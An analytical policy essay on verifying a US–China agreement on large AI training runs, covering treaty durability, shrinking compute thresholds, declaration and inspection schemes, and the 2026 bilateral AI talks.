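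Having many members helps a treaty last if it can work without any one of them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived North Korea's exit because its other members still wanted to know about one another. The Iran deal had eight participants, but it unravelled when the United States left, because American sanctions mattered more to Iran's economy than anything the others could offer. An AI treaty would be like the Iran deal in this respect. Fifty more members would help against hidden data centres in third countries, but they could not replace the United States or China.

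The benefits of membership do more to keep countries in a treaty when no single government controls them. A country outside the Chemical Weapons Convention loses trade in certain chemicals with all the members, whereas Iran's sanctions relief under the nuclear deal depended on the US president. Tying access to advanced chips to membership of an AI treaty would influence China less than most countries, because China is trying to make its own chips and would suspect that the United States might cut off the supply anyway.

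Regular contact among inspectors helps clear up misunderstandings, but it didn't save any of the three agreements that ended. The harm from losing contact is easier to see. Suppose inspectors are locked out of a data centre for three months, and it can supply 7.2 million chip-hours a month. When they return, they can't account for 21.6 million chip-hours, enough for four forbidden runs of 5 million chip-hours each. Sealed devices that kept recording during a political dispute would preserve the evidence until the two sides were talking again, provided the host didn't interfere with them.

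The ability to change the rules has the best record of the six. Nuclear and chemical inspectors got new powers or new lists after embarrassing events, while the INF Treaty could not be expanded to include China and New START could not be extended a second time. But the causation may partly run the other way, since governments that still value an agreement are more willing to repair it.

Money seems to matter least for a verification system's survival. The OPCW was missing a quarter of its budget in November 2026 and still had all its members. But shortages reduce the number of inspections, which makes the system less valuable.

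Egel and Vaynman suggest another feature, penalties written into the agreement, so that governments can punish a violation without leaving. The Iran deal let any participant trigger a "snapback" of United Nations sanctions, and Britain, France and Germany did so in 2025. Six Security Council resolutions came back into force, though Iran disputes this. The snapback imposed a penalty but did not get inspectors back into the bombed sites. This was a very hard test of the idea, because it came after a war and seven years after the United States left the deal.

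### Changes of government

Domestic support is the hardest condition to maintain because the people who gave it leave office. The Senate approved the INF Treaty almost unanimously, but 31 years later a president withdrew the United States from it without needing a Senate vote. The Iran deal never had Republican support and lasted less than three years.

Even a small risk of withdrawal at each election adds up over decades. Suppose every new presidential term brings a 15% chance that the United States will leave an AI treaty. The chance that it is still a member after five terms (20 years) is 0.85^5, or about 44%. If support in both parties cut the risk to 5% a term, that chance would rise to 77%. China has no competitive elections, but a new leader there could also reverse the policy, with less warning.

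In her dissertation *Enemies in Agreement*, Jane Vaynman argues that volatile domestic politics, though a threat to treaties, also help explain why adversaries make formal agreements and how much monitoring they include. A government that expects its rival's leadership to change cannot rely on what it knows about the current leaders, so it has more reason to want a formal way of gathering information.

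Both effects are plausible. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise made the INF inspections possible, and Western governments had good reason to secure them before a less cooperative leader replaced him. Volatility is therefore a reason to agree quickly while both governments are willing, and then to make the agreement awkward to leave, which a long notice period would help to do. The INF Treaty required six months' notice, which is less than the time needed to build a missile force but enough for two consecutive 90-day training runs. An AI treaty could require a year's notice and keep inspectors in place throughout, although a government determined to leave could still expel them.

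### Does being checked build trust?

Studies by psychologists and economists give reason to doubt that years of successful inspections would make rivals trust each other, and so make a treaty safer with age. The studies tested something similar on individuals.

Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan's *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust* (2002) reported two laboratory experiments in which people repeatedly decided whether to trust a partner. Some could use binding contracts that enforced cooperation, while others could use only non-binding ones, which amounted to a promise. Binding contracts produced more cooperation while they lasted. But when the experimenters removed them, trust dropped sharply, because people had attributed their partner's good behaviour to the contract. Those with non-binding contracts had more reason to credit the partner, and their trust held up better.

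In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested how people respond to being controlled. One player, the agent, started with 120 points and could give some to another, the principal, who received double the amount. Before the agent chose, the principal could impose a minimum or leave the agent free. When the available minimum was 5 points, free agents gave about 25 on average and controlled agents about 12. When it was 10, the averages were about 23 and 17.5. Many agents said they saw control as a sign of distrust. When the minimum was 20, control no longer made a significant difference, because it forced the selfish agents to give more.

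Later evidence suggests the effect is real but often smaller. In 2012, Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the low and medium versions with 476 people. They again found that control made some people less generous, but usually not enough to make control a bad choice for the principal.

Students playing for small sums for an hour are a poor model of governments with armies. Most of Falk and Kosfeld's agents were willing to give something for nothing, and control reduced that willingness. Rival governments have little such willingness to begin with, so control has less to reduce. Falk and Kosfeld also found that agents gave more when the experimenters imposed the 10-point minimum than when the principal chose to impose it. Inspections that apply equally to every country resemble the experimenters' rule, and probably cause less offence than a demand to inspect one suspected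 country.

The result applies better to the people inside a monitored company. An engineer who might have voluntarily mentioned an odd reading may keep quiet if inspectors treat everyone as a suspect. Light but insulting checks could be the worst choice, since they would annoy honest staff without stopping a cheat.

Malhotra and Murnighan's result applies more easily to states, because it depends on a sound inference. Suppose officials think a rival government is equally likely to be one that would keep a treaty voluntarily or one that would keep it only under inspection. If inspections are good enough to deter cheating, both kinds of government comply every year. After ten years without a violation, the officials should still put the chances at 50–50. They have learned that inspection works, but hardly anything about what the rival would do without it.

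This is a good reason not to end inspections as a reward for a clean record. Inspections under the INF Treaty ended after the agreed 13 years, and Russia was probably developing the banned missile within a few years. Nobody can show that ending the inspections caused this. But if people accept a treaty because of its checks, it will need those checks for as long as it lasts.

### A limit that keeps shrinking

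The IAEA has defined a significant quantity of plutonium as 8 kilograms since the 1970s. A limit on AI training could not stay fixed for that long, because the computing needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated how fast, using language models built between 2012 and 2023. They found that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If it halves every h months, a model that takes 5 million chip-hours today will take

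5,000,000 / 2^(t/h)

chip-hours after t months. The treaty's limit would have to fall at the same rate.

| Halving time | Chip-hours needed after 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 841,000 | 13,100 |
| 8 months | 221,000 | 153 |
| 5 months | 34,000 | Less than 1 |

The ten-year figures shouldn't be taken literally, because progress this fast would probably meet some limit. But even after three years, the highest estimate is about 25 times the lowest, so negotiators cannot write a reliable schedule into the treaty. Faster chips add to the problem, because a chip-hour in 2030 will contain more computing than one today. Counting mathematical operations instead of chip-hours would correct for the faster chips.

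A smaller limit also needs better instruments. If the computing needed for a forbidden run halves every 8 months, then in about two and a half years a run that takes 5 million chip-hours today will fit within a 5% error in the monthly total for a data centre with 10,000 chips. From then on, inspectors relying on power meters could not rule out a violation at even one such site.

The European Union has already tried an adjustable threshold. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can change that figure without a new law. Rival governments would be less willing to delegate the power to change a threshold. Under a procedure like the chemical treaty's, either the United States or China could object to every reduction, and the country with the better algorithms would be tempted to do so.

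Negotiators could reverse the default, so that the limit falls every six months unless both countries agree to stop it. A joint technical committee could recommend the size of each cut. The committee would probably underestimate how fast training methods are improving, because its members would see only published research and companies keep their best methods secret. Somewhat larger cuts than it recommended would therefore be safer, but they would bring more universities and small companies under inspection each time, which could weaken domestic support for the treaty.

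A longer-lasting solution would also have to slow the improvement in algorithms, which is the purpose of the proposed restrictions on AI research. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halved every 8 months, it would fall by a factor of about 180 during a five-year pause like the one in Plan A. A treaty that limits only compute may have just a few years before its instruments become too coarse, and its members would need to use that time to develop and test replacements.

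## A worked case: the United States and China declare large AI training runs

A treaty that only requires warning should be easier to accept than one that stops development. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, built his case around this idea. His treaty between the United States and China would ban any training run above a set amount of compute unless its developer had declared it in advance and allowed monitoring.

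Daley thinks this would suit both governments only if neither expected a small lead to last, and if each would gain less from secrecy than it would lose by having to mount an emergency response to a surprise from the other. He assumes these conditions without trying to show that they hold. He also leaves out other countries, though a real treaty would need the cooperation of any that host large numbers of chips.

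### From declaration to penalty

Daley names no threshold, so this example uses 5 million chip-hours. On chips that do about 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, that is 9 × 10^24 operations, close to the European Union's threshold of 10^25. In the example, an American company plans to train a model in Ohio for 90 days, using 5,600 of a data centre's 10,000 chips. The run will take about 12 million chip-hours, so the company declares the site, the dates, the number of chips and the planned total.

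A developer could most easily get round this rule by training a model for 4.9 million chip-hours, stopping, and continuing the next month in what is supposedly a new run. The treaty therefore has to add up all the training that goes into one model, wherever it takes place. It also has to list the chips it covers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce such agreements, considers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics cards could also be used to violate them. Declarations would also give no warning of some new abilities, because reasoning models can improve without another training run by computing for longer when they answer a question.

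National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which network taps collect the evidence and computers with no outside connection check a random sample of it. In Ohio the most important records would cover the 9.5 million chip-hours outside the declared run, because these could hide a second run of more than 5 million chip-hours. The records could identify every pass of data through a model, along with when it happened and on which chips. Verifying the treaty takes far less detail than this, which is a good reason to keep the full records on the company's premises.

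Relying on national law means relying on national regulators. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how treaties might fail in China, warns that Chinese regulators can lack the independence, power or incentives to uphold even national law consistently. It suggests that civil nuclear power is a more hopeful precedent, because IAEA inspectors in that field work alongside two Chinese bodies that sit inside Party-led ministries. American negotiators probably can't get an independent Chinese regulator, but they could ask for a competent one whose work outsiders can check.

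A technical secretariat run by both governments would receive short reports and compare them with chip inventories and other evidence. A monthly report from a site in Ohio might list 7.2 million available chip-hours, of which 4 million went to the declared run, 3 million went to customers' queries and 0.2 million were unexplained.

When the evidence suggests a violation, the secretariat would ask for managed access to the site. It would have to ask before the unexplained total reached 5 million, because a forbidden run might be over by then. A trigger of 1 million would be safer, but more inspections would result from bookkeeping errors. If both governments had to approve a visit, the accused could block it. The chemical treaty avoids this problem by letting only a large majority stop an inspection, but that cannot work with two members. Each government would therefore need the right to order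 a visit alone, with a yearly limit to discourage using visits to gather secrets.

The two governments would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and how to respond to one. Daley suggests closer inspection, or suspending access to each other's markets. Deterrence should be easier here than under a cap, because an honest developer may train the same model openly. In the earlier example, a government that gained 10 units from cheating and stood to lose 30 needed to face a 25% chance of detection to be deterred. If training openly brings 7 of the 10 units, hiding it gains only 3 more, and a chance of about 9% is enough.

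The market penalty looks weaker. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Washington tightened China's access to advanced chips again in November, and that Chinese buyers had ordered few of the best chips still available to them. A threat to cut off chips puts little pressure on a country that is already learning to manage without them, so the penalty would have to come from other trade.

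Even if all this worked as designed, each party would still have to take some things on faith.

| Stage | A government | A firm | A citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The rival has listed every large data centre | Foreign competitors declare their runs too | The declared model will be safe, which nobody has promised |
| Records | The rival's regulators punish false records | The taps copy nothing beyond the agreed data | Police and tax officials will never get the records |
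| Reports | The rival's staff don't pass them to their spies | Nobody can work out its plans from the totals | The public summary matches the secret reports |
| Visit | The rival will open the gate in time | The suspicion is genuine | Officials are neither hiding a suspicion nor inflating it |
| Penalty | Its own leaders will accept the cost of imposing one | It won't suffer for another company's breach | Leaders won't overlook a breach to save a trade deal |

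A government can test several of these for itself, for example by ordering a visit and seeing whether the inspectors are let in, but a citizen can test almost none of them.

### Can better monitoring make things worse?

Daley's central claim is that the problems of verification reinforce one another, so solving one can worsen the next. A country that fears spying restricts access, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents in the other country use that doubt to demand more assurance. Providing it requires more access, which revives the fear of spying.

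He thinks AI speeds this up because software that can spot a forbidden run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data. The rival could use monthly totals from Ohio to work out how often the company starts experiments and how often its chips break down. By combining the totals with satellite pictures, job advertisements and research papers, it might learn when the company's next model is due. It can also store the totals and analyse them years later with better software.

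Simple arithmetic can test the claim. Suppose each report gives the verifying party d points of detection and costs the inspected party s points of secrecy. The verifying party needs D points in all, and the inspected party can afford to lose S. Some number of reports will satisfy both if

d/s ≥ D/S.

Suppose each report adds 2 points of detection (d) and reduces secrecy by 1 point (s). The deal needs 40 points of detection (D) and fails if more than 25 points of secrecy are lost (S). Twenty reports are then enough, and they reduce secrecy by 20 points. If new software doubles both detection and leakage per report, ten reports are enough and the loss is still 20 points, so nobody is worse off. If it doubles detection but triples leakage, ten reports reduce secrecy by 30 points and the deal fails. Better monitoring therefore does harm only when it increases leakage by a larger factor than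 detection.

The formula leaves out two things that help Daley's case. A country that hands over fewer reports in future still cannot take back the ones it has already delivered. If new software triples what the first 20 reveal, the loss rises from 20 points to 60. The required amount of detection can also rise for political reasons. If opponents push it from 40 points to 60, even the old software needs 30 reports, which is too many.

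Better monitoring has helped nuclear arms control in some cases but not others. Improved seismology led Washington to ask for fewer inspections in 1963, and improved satellites helped make SALT I possible. But in 1999, plans for a large monitoring network did not settle the Senate's doubts about muffled explosions. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, notes that muffling was a real technique, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, so each side could choose the assumptions that suited it. The improved seismology and satellites worked from outside and needed no extra access. Data centre monitoring does need it, which makes Daley's loop more likely there.

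Gan reaches a more hopeful result with a formal model of a pause. Cheaper monitoring makes the agreement last longer, while growing compute shortens it, because a secret project then reaches the frozen frontier sooner and leaves less time to respond. In Gan's simulation, the agreement lasts until month 25.5 with verified safety research by both countries, and until month 31.8 with the cost of monitoring halved. The two views are compatible if the cost of monitoring includes the value of lost secrets. Monitoring that requires less money but exposes more secrets could then shorten an agreement.

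Daley proposes "filterability", which means that monitoring should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. The Lawfare article on privacy-preserving computation gives an optimistic assessment of cryptography's ability to do this. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he considers filterability unproven across a whole treaty against a hostile state. These safeguards also could not limit what spies learn outside the monitoring.

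He also wants an independent panel to test proposed ways of cheating, under assumptions both sides agree on beforehand, and to publish how uncertain the results are. A senator who said that a trick made the treaty unverifiable would then have to address the trick's measured success rate. I expect this would slow the loop more than cryptography does, because demand for more assurance drives the loop.

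### A stricter treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a far more demanding treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It aims to prevent the development of superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until somebody can build it safely. They think this could take decades. The draft's two thresholds come to roughly the following on the chips in the Ohio example.

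| Operations used in training | Chip-hours | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | Below 5,600 | No restriction |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | 5,600 to 560,000 | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Above 560,000 | Banned |

DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which both already existed in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations to train. The rules proposed by Scher and colleagues would have banned both runs, while a threshold of 5 million chip-hours would not have required the developers to declare them.

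An executive council led by the United States and China would govern the treaty. Intelligence agencies and police would track down existing chips, and governments would move them into monitored data centres. Groups of chips equivalent to up to about 16 Nvidia H100s could stay outside. Sixteen H100s would take about four years to complete a banned training run, but only two weeks to reach the range that requires approval. The draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify, and inspectors would enforce this ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

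These wider checks make acceptance harder. A university with 100 chips could reach the lower threshold in less than three days, so academic scientists would need permission for work that Daley's treaty doesn't cover. Firms would lose the right to build their next product. The instruments would also have to be much more accurate, because a 5% error in one month's total for the Ohio site would be about 65 times the lower threshold. Officials who question scientists about their ideas could easily start asking about other subjects. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* acknowledges that governments could misuse such methods, and that research on them could help evaders.

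Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets, create some openings for authoritarian abuse and deprive people of useful AI. They accept these drawbacks because they think the likely alternative is human extinction, and they concede that the political will does not yet exist.

A stricter treaty solves some problems that a milder one leaves open. Limits on research would slow the algorithmic improvements that make any compute threshold obsolete. A secret data centre would be easier to notice if most chips were in a few known places. Inspectors would also have less to argue about, because every very large run would be a breach. But these advantages matter only to a government that already wants to stop. The extra checks would be a heavy burden, with little benefit, for a government that only wants to avoid surprises.

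American critics are likely to reject even the milder version. NIPP (2026), a defence policy think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI like a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. It also argues that China is behind in foundation models and hardware, so China would benefit from slowing everyone else down. The second argument is a serious objection to a ban, since the United States would have more to give up, but it has much less force against Daley's treaty because that treaty doesn't slow anyone down.

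### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

Researchers from both sides have begun working on the problem together. In a paper published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026, Shih and eleven colleagues, including Song Yuxin, Lu Chuanying, Zhang Xueyu and Wang Dong, ask how to turn broad goals for AI into concrete, checkable claims. They group the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

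Shih and colleagues treat oversight, proof and infrastructure as complementary approaches, which makes sense because they fail in different ways. For the Ohio run, oversight could mean auditors who read the company's records and question its staff. Proof could mean cryptographic evidence that a computation took place as declared, and infrastructure could mean readings from the chips, the network or the power supply.

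The paper cautions that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies. It does not commit either government to anything. Its main value is probably that it gives negotiators a shared list of claims and methods, so they can skip some of the argument over definitions that held up the test ban talks.

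### A gradual path

The two countries need not begin with on-site inspections. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete system early, with enough legal authority and precedent to close the gaps quickly once governments want to. It would make sense for the two countries to start with the least revealing steps and gradually move to more revealing ones.

| Step | What the two countries do | What they must show before the next step |
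|---|---|---|
| Expert exchange | Agree on units, definitions and likely ways to cheat | Both teams get the same total from the same sample records |
| Pilots on small clusters | Hide test runs for each other to find | Measured rates of detection, false alarms and leakage |
| Domestic audits | Check their own companies by a common method | Auditors find errors that the other side helped to plant |
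| Bilateral declarations | Announce large runs to each other | Declarations fit the evidence from satellites, power use and chip sales |
| Inspections | Visit declared and suspected sites | Visits settle most doubts without serious leaks |

Starting with experts has a precedent. A Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the monitoring system for the complete nuclear test ban. Daley cites this as evidence that joint testing can come before political agreement, but he thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with separate national exercises.

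The pilots would need enough trials to show how reliable the method is. If visiting engineers found all of 29 hidden test runs, both sides could be 95% confident that the method catches at least 90% of such runs. Finding three out of three could also be publicized as a perfect record, but it would prove very little. Even a good result with 100 chips might not hold for 10,000. Lucid Computing's test site, described in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, is a good model for one side of such a pilot.

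Domestic audits matter because self-reporting is no substitute for outside oversight, a point that the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes about existing rules in the European Union, the United States and China. The auditors under the White House accord could learn to count compute as well as check safety controls. Competitors might be stricter, since they have a strong reason to look for faults. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. The company under test would worry, though, that its rival was also looking for other information.

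Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe checks that could be in place in about a year, covering where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They suggest that these could also help to monitor an international agreement. But the checks are meant to enforce American export controls, so Beijing would hardly regard them as neutral. The checks would have to apply to chips in America as well.

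Governments could make declarations easier by starting with finished runs, whose secrets are less valuable. This would give no warning of new runs, but it would let each side check whether the other's figures were plausible. Governments could add advance notice later.

A gradual path takes long enough for the compute threshold to become outdated. If each of the first four steps took a year, and compute needs kept halving every 8 months, a model that takes 5 million chip-hours to train today would take about 78,000 by the first inspection. The steps therefore have to overlap, with pilots starting before the experts have settled every definition. Harack and colleagues argue that near-term research and policy can lower the costs and security risks of a later agreement, which is a reason to fund pilots even while a treaty looks unlikely.

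### Official talks in December 2026

The two governments have only begun this process. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of President Trump's meeting with President Xi Jinping in May 2026, but Washington issued no matching statement. The paper also says that no single American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models, deciding on releases or conducting the diplomacy, and that China has a similar problem. In both countries, the people who know how to test models often have no authority. The developers sent their July request for pacing tools to the US government, but joint tests would also need Beijing's support.

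In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York, and the two sides discussed a system for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Xi's subsequent visit to Washington produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents.

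The American and Chinese accounts used different terms for the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had accepted the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "artificial intelligence". The difference is harmless in a press statement, but a treaty would need one definition.

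Chinese state television's commentary account expected the next round to cover how to grade risks, which incidents to report and how fast, and how to involve more countries (玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, "What the China–US AI dialogue in November will discuss"). Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

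Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. The agreement would also be much harder to verify than a training run, since an inspector would have to know who or what made a decision inside a military headquarters.

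None of these agreements requires either country to declare a training run, keep records or admit an inspector. The incident channel comes closest to Daley's idea because it is also meant to prevent surprise, but each government decides what to report. A useful next step would be for the dialogue's experts to work through a few imaginary declarations together, which would reveal no secrets.

The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. The prime minister's office announced on 30 November that Britain would use the position to seek a "Manchester Compact", so far only a proposal, on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks on AI.
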